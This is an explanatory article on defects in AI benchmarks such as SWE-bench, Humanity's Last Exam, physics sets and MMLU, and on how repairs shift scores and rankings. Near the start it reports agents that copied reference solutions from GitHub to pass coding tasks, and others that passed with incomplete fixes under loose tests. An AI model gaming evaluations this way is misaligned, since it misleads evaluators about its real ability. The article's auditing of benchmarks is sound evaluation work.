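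Models can pass broken tasks. The best model had reached 80.3% on the public tasks. If 30% of them were broken, sound tasks could account for at most 70 points, so at least 10 points came from broken ones. Loose tests let incomplete fixes pass, and some agents looked up the answer. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that one model copied the reference solution from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 tasks that it "solved". With GitHub blocked, it still passed only 237 of them.

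The counts for the same 731 tasks vary widely:

| Reviewers | What they counted | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | Broken tasks | 200 | 27% |
| OpenAI, engineers | Broken tasks | 249 | 34% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Overly strict tests | 258 | 35% |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | Tasks repaired or removed | 480 | 66% |

The last figure includes every task the builders changed or removed, even those without a confirmed flaw. For 223 of the 480 tasks, the builders changed only the grading files, for example to stop running unrelated tests. For another 21, the change or removal didn't fix a confirmed flaw. That leaves 236 tasks, or 32%, which is close to the other counts. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because some grading-file changes fixed real failures, such as tests that ran out of memory.

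### Humanity's Last Exam

The questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* came from nearly 1,000 experts, who competed for $500,000 in prizes. The organizers logged over 70,000 attempts to submit a question, and about 13,000 questions passed the difficulty screen.

Reviewers with graduate degrees then scored each question one to three times and suggested improvements. In a second round, the organizers and their most thorough reviewers chose which questions to include. The instructions gave an estimate of three to five minutes per review, and reviewers did not have to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. The correctness of answers that were hard to check therefore depended largely on the people who wrote them.

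The organizers acknowledged this limitation and invited the public to report errors. They also had experts audit two samples of 200 questions and gave the authors a chance to respond. They revised or removed questions after the first audit, and estimated from the second that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public set. A separate check of biology, chemistry and health questions found a rate of about 18%. Counting every question that even one expert disputed would have raised that rate to 25%, because one reviewer sometimes knew of an old paper that the others had missed.

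*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rechecked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts judged each question, answer and worked solution, and models attempted each question eight times. A second group of experts then decided whether each item could stay as it was. For flawed items that seemed repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections, and experts chose between them or combined them.

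| Result | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed without changes | 668 | 26.7% |
| Revised and confirmed | 1,143 | 45.7% |
| Uncertain | 689 | 27.6% |

This doesn't mean that 73% of the exam was wrong, because an item counted as uncertain if the experts still disagreed or if settling it required an outside authority or knowledge that the team lacked. The repair stage also covered only mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so a doubtful history question had little chance of being confirmed. Zhai and colleagues were deliberately strict because they would rather leave out some sound items than include flawed ones.

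The revised group also includes items whose only fault was in the worked solution, which doesn't affect the score. The published results allow a rough estimate of how many items had a change to the question or answer. GPT-5.2's score rose by 9.95 percentage points on all text-only questions and by 38.04 points on those with such a change. If the whole rise came from the changed questions, their share was

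9.95 / 38.04 ≈ 0.26

The same calculation for the other six models in the published table gives between 24% and 29%. So the team changed the question or answer in about a quarter of the text-only items. Some of these changes only corrected notation, but the uncertain group probably contains more errors.

Most models' overall scores rose by 7 to 10 points. Models also suggested repairs, which may have favored answers that models tend to give and so caused part of the rise. Experts made the final decisions, which should limit this effect.

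### Faulty items and faulty grading in physics

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) separated faulty items from faulty grading in six physics benchmarks, including the physics part of *Humanity's Last Exam*. In four of the benchmarks, physicists reviewed the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed in every attempt. They attributed each failure to the item if the question or reference answer was defective, to the grader if it had rejected a correct response, and otherwise to the model.

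| Benchmark | Failed questions | Faulty item | Faulty grading | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

The model was wrong in fewer than 5% of these cases. PHYBench's grader compares the form of two formulas, so it gave no points for P/(3√6) when the reference answer was the equivalent √6P/18. A better grader could correct all 40 such cases at once, without any rewriting of the questions. The 86 faulty items in HLE-Physics each need their own repair. They make up 43% of its 202 text-only questions, which is again a minimum because the physicists didn't review the questions the model had passed.

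Experts reviewed items in the other two benchmarks regardless of how models had done on them. They found faults in 30 of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark and 21 of the 56 they checked in CritPt, and repaired nearly all of the faulty questions.

The categories are not always easy to distinguish. Two physicists reviewed 196 of the 250 failed questions and chose the same category for 71% of them. Most of their disagreements were about whether the item or the grader was at fault, and a third reviewer settled each one. The reviewers had seen a model's preliminary assessment, which may have influenced them.

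### MMLU, an older example

In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The experts marked more than 9% of these 5,700 questions, which make up MMLU-Redux, as flawed. Weighting each subject by its share of the full test gives an estimate of 6.49% for MMLU as a whole.

Flaw rates vary widely around the average. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions were flawed, and many of these had the wrong option marked as correct. Other faults arose when software copied questions from textbooks and exams. In chemistry, for example, part of a multi-line question could end up as option A, which pushed out the real option D.

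### Why reviewers missed the defects

Question authors often don't notice their own assumptions. One CritPt question asks for the lowest energy of a magnetic system without giving the formula for its energy. Physicists use two conventions for such systems, and the answers differ by a factor of four. A reviewer from the same field may use the same convention as the author and not notice that the formula is missing. A question in *Humanity's Last Exam* asks what share of one model's draft words an identical second model would accept. The reference answer is "less than 1" because computer chips round numbers slightly differently, but in theory the answer is exactly 1.

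OpenAI points out that programmers usually write the tests found in coding benchmarks to confirm one particular change, not to judge every possible solution. Such a test can even preserve a mistake. *swe bench pro is even worse* describes a SWE-Bench Pro task in which the original programmers had made the operator "is not one of" do the same as "is one of". They later fixed it, but the benchmark still has the old test, which fails a correct solution.

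Much of the problem in *Humanity's Last Exam* comes from reviewers' lack of time and expertise, since a few minutes are rarely enough to check a research-level answer. More reviewers do not necessarily help if they only read the item. Three engineers had read each task in SWE-bench Verified, but a test that requires a name the task never states looks reasonable when read alongside a solution that uses that name. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, engineers therefore implemented each revised instruction without seeing the original task or its solution, and the builders kept the revision only if the new solution passed the hidden tests. Engineers needed 404 hours to review 200 flagged tasks, about two hours each.

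Other defects show up only when strong models attempt the item, because weaker models also fail many sound items. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, two agents followed the instructions and reported the name "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample". A weaker agent might never have got far enough to reveal the mismatch.

A defect can also go unnoticed if a strong model solves the task because it saw the solution in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI staff considered almost impossible. One task required a setting called "edit_only", which the description doesn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the software had added this setting around version 4.1.

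### How corrections change scores and rankings

Correcting overly strict tests and wrong reference answers raises scores, while correcting loose tests lowers them. Aggarwal and Hu had a model relax the strict tests in the SWE-bench Verified tasks they had flagged, then regraded 2,186 failed fixes from the top 30 agents. Of these, 61% passed, which would raise the agents' scores by about 7 to 12 percentage points. But when they forced the model to relax tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed fixes also passed, so some of the gain may come from tests that had become too loose. SWE-ABS instead strengthened loose tests, which changed the rank of all 30 agents.

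Rankings can also stay the same when scores change a lot. The seven models in the table by Zhai and colleagues kept their order after the corrections, except that one tie was broken. The gap between Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 shrank from 15.5 to 11.8 points.

Small sets can make a change in rank look more important than it is. On PHYBench, GPT-5.6-Sol moved from last of three models to first, but its final lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro was one correct attempt out of 348. On MMLU's virology questions, one version of Llama 3.1 rose from eighth of ten models to joint first after Gema and colleagues removed the flawed questions. Only 43 questions were left, and the four models tied for first answered just one more correctly than the next three.

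Removing items also raises a score automatically if the model had failed them. On HLE-Physics, GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after Ansari and colleagues removed the 86 faulty questions. It had answered an average of about 95.5 of the original 202 correctly. If all of those were among the 116 questions that remained, removal alone would have raised its score to

95.5 / 116 ≈ 82%

The rise therefore shows that many of the model's failures were on faulty questions, but not that the model could solve repaired versions of them. CMT-Benchmark provides better evidence that it could, because the experts repaired 29 of the 50 questions and removed only one. The model's score on that benchmark rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

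The choice of which failures to audit can also favor one model. In HLE-Physics, the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed. A faulty question that only Gemini 3.1 Pro had failed would have stayed in the set and kept lowering Gemini's score. GPT-5.6-Sol's lead over Gemini grew from about 6 to 14 points, which this selection may partly explain. An audit meant to support a ranking should therefore cover every ranked model's failures and a sample of its successes.

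In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The publisher of a ranking would have to disclose the audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on any cleaner subset. With both scores, readers can see whether a model's lead depends on the flawed items.
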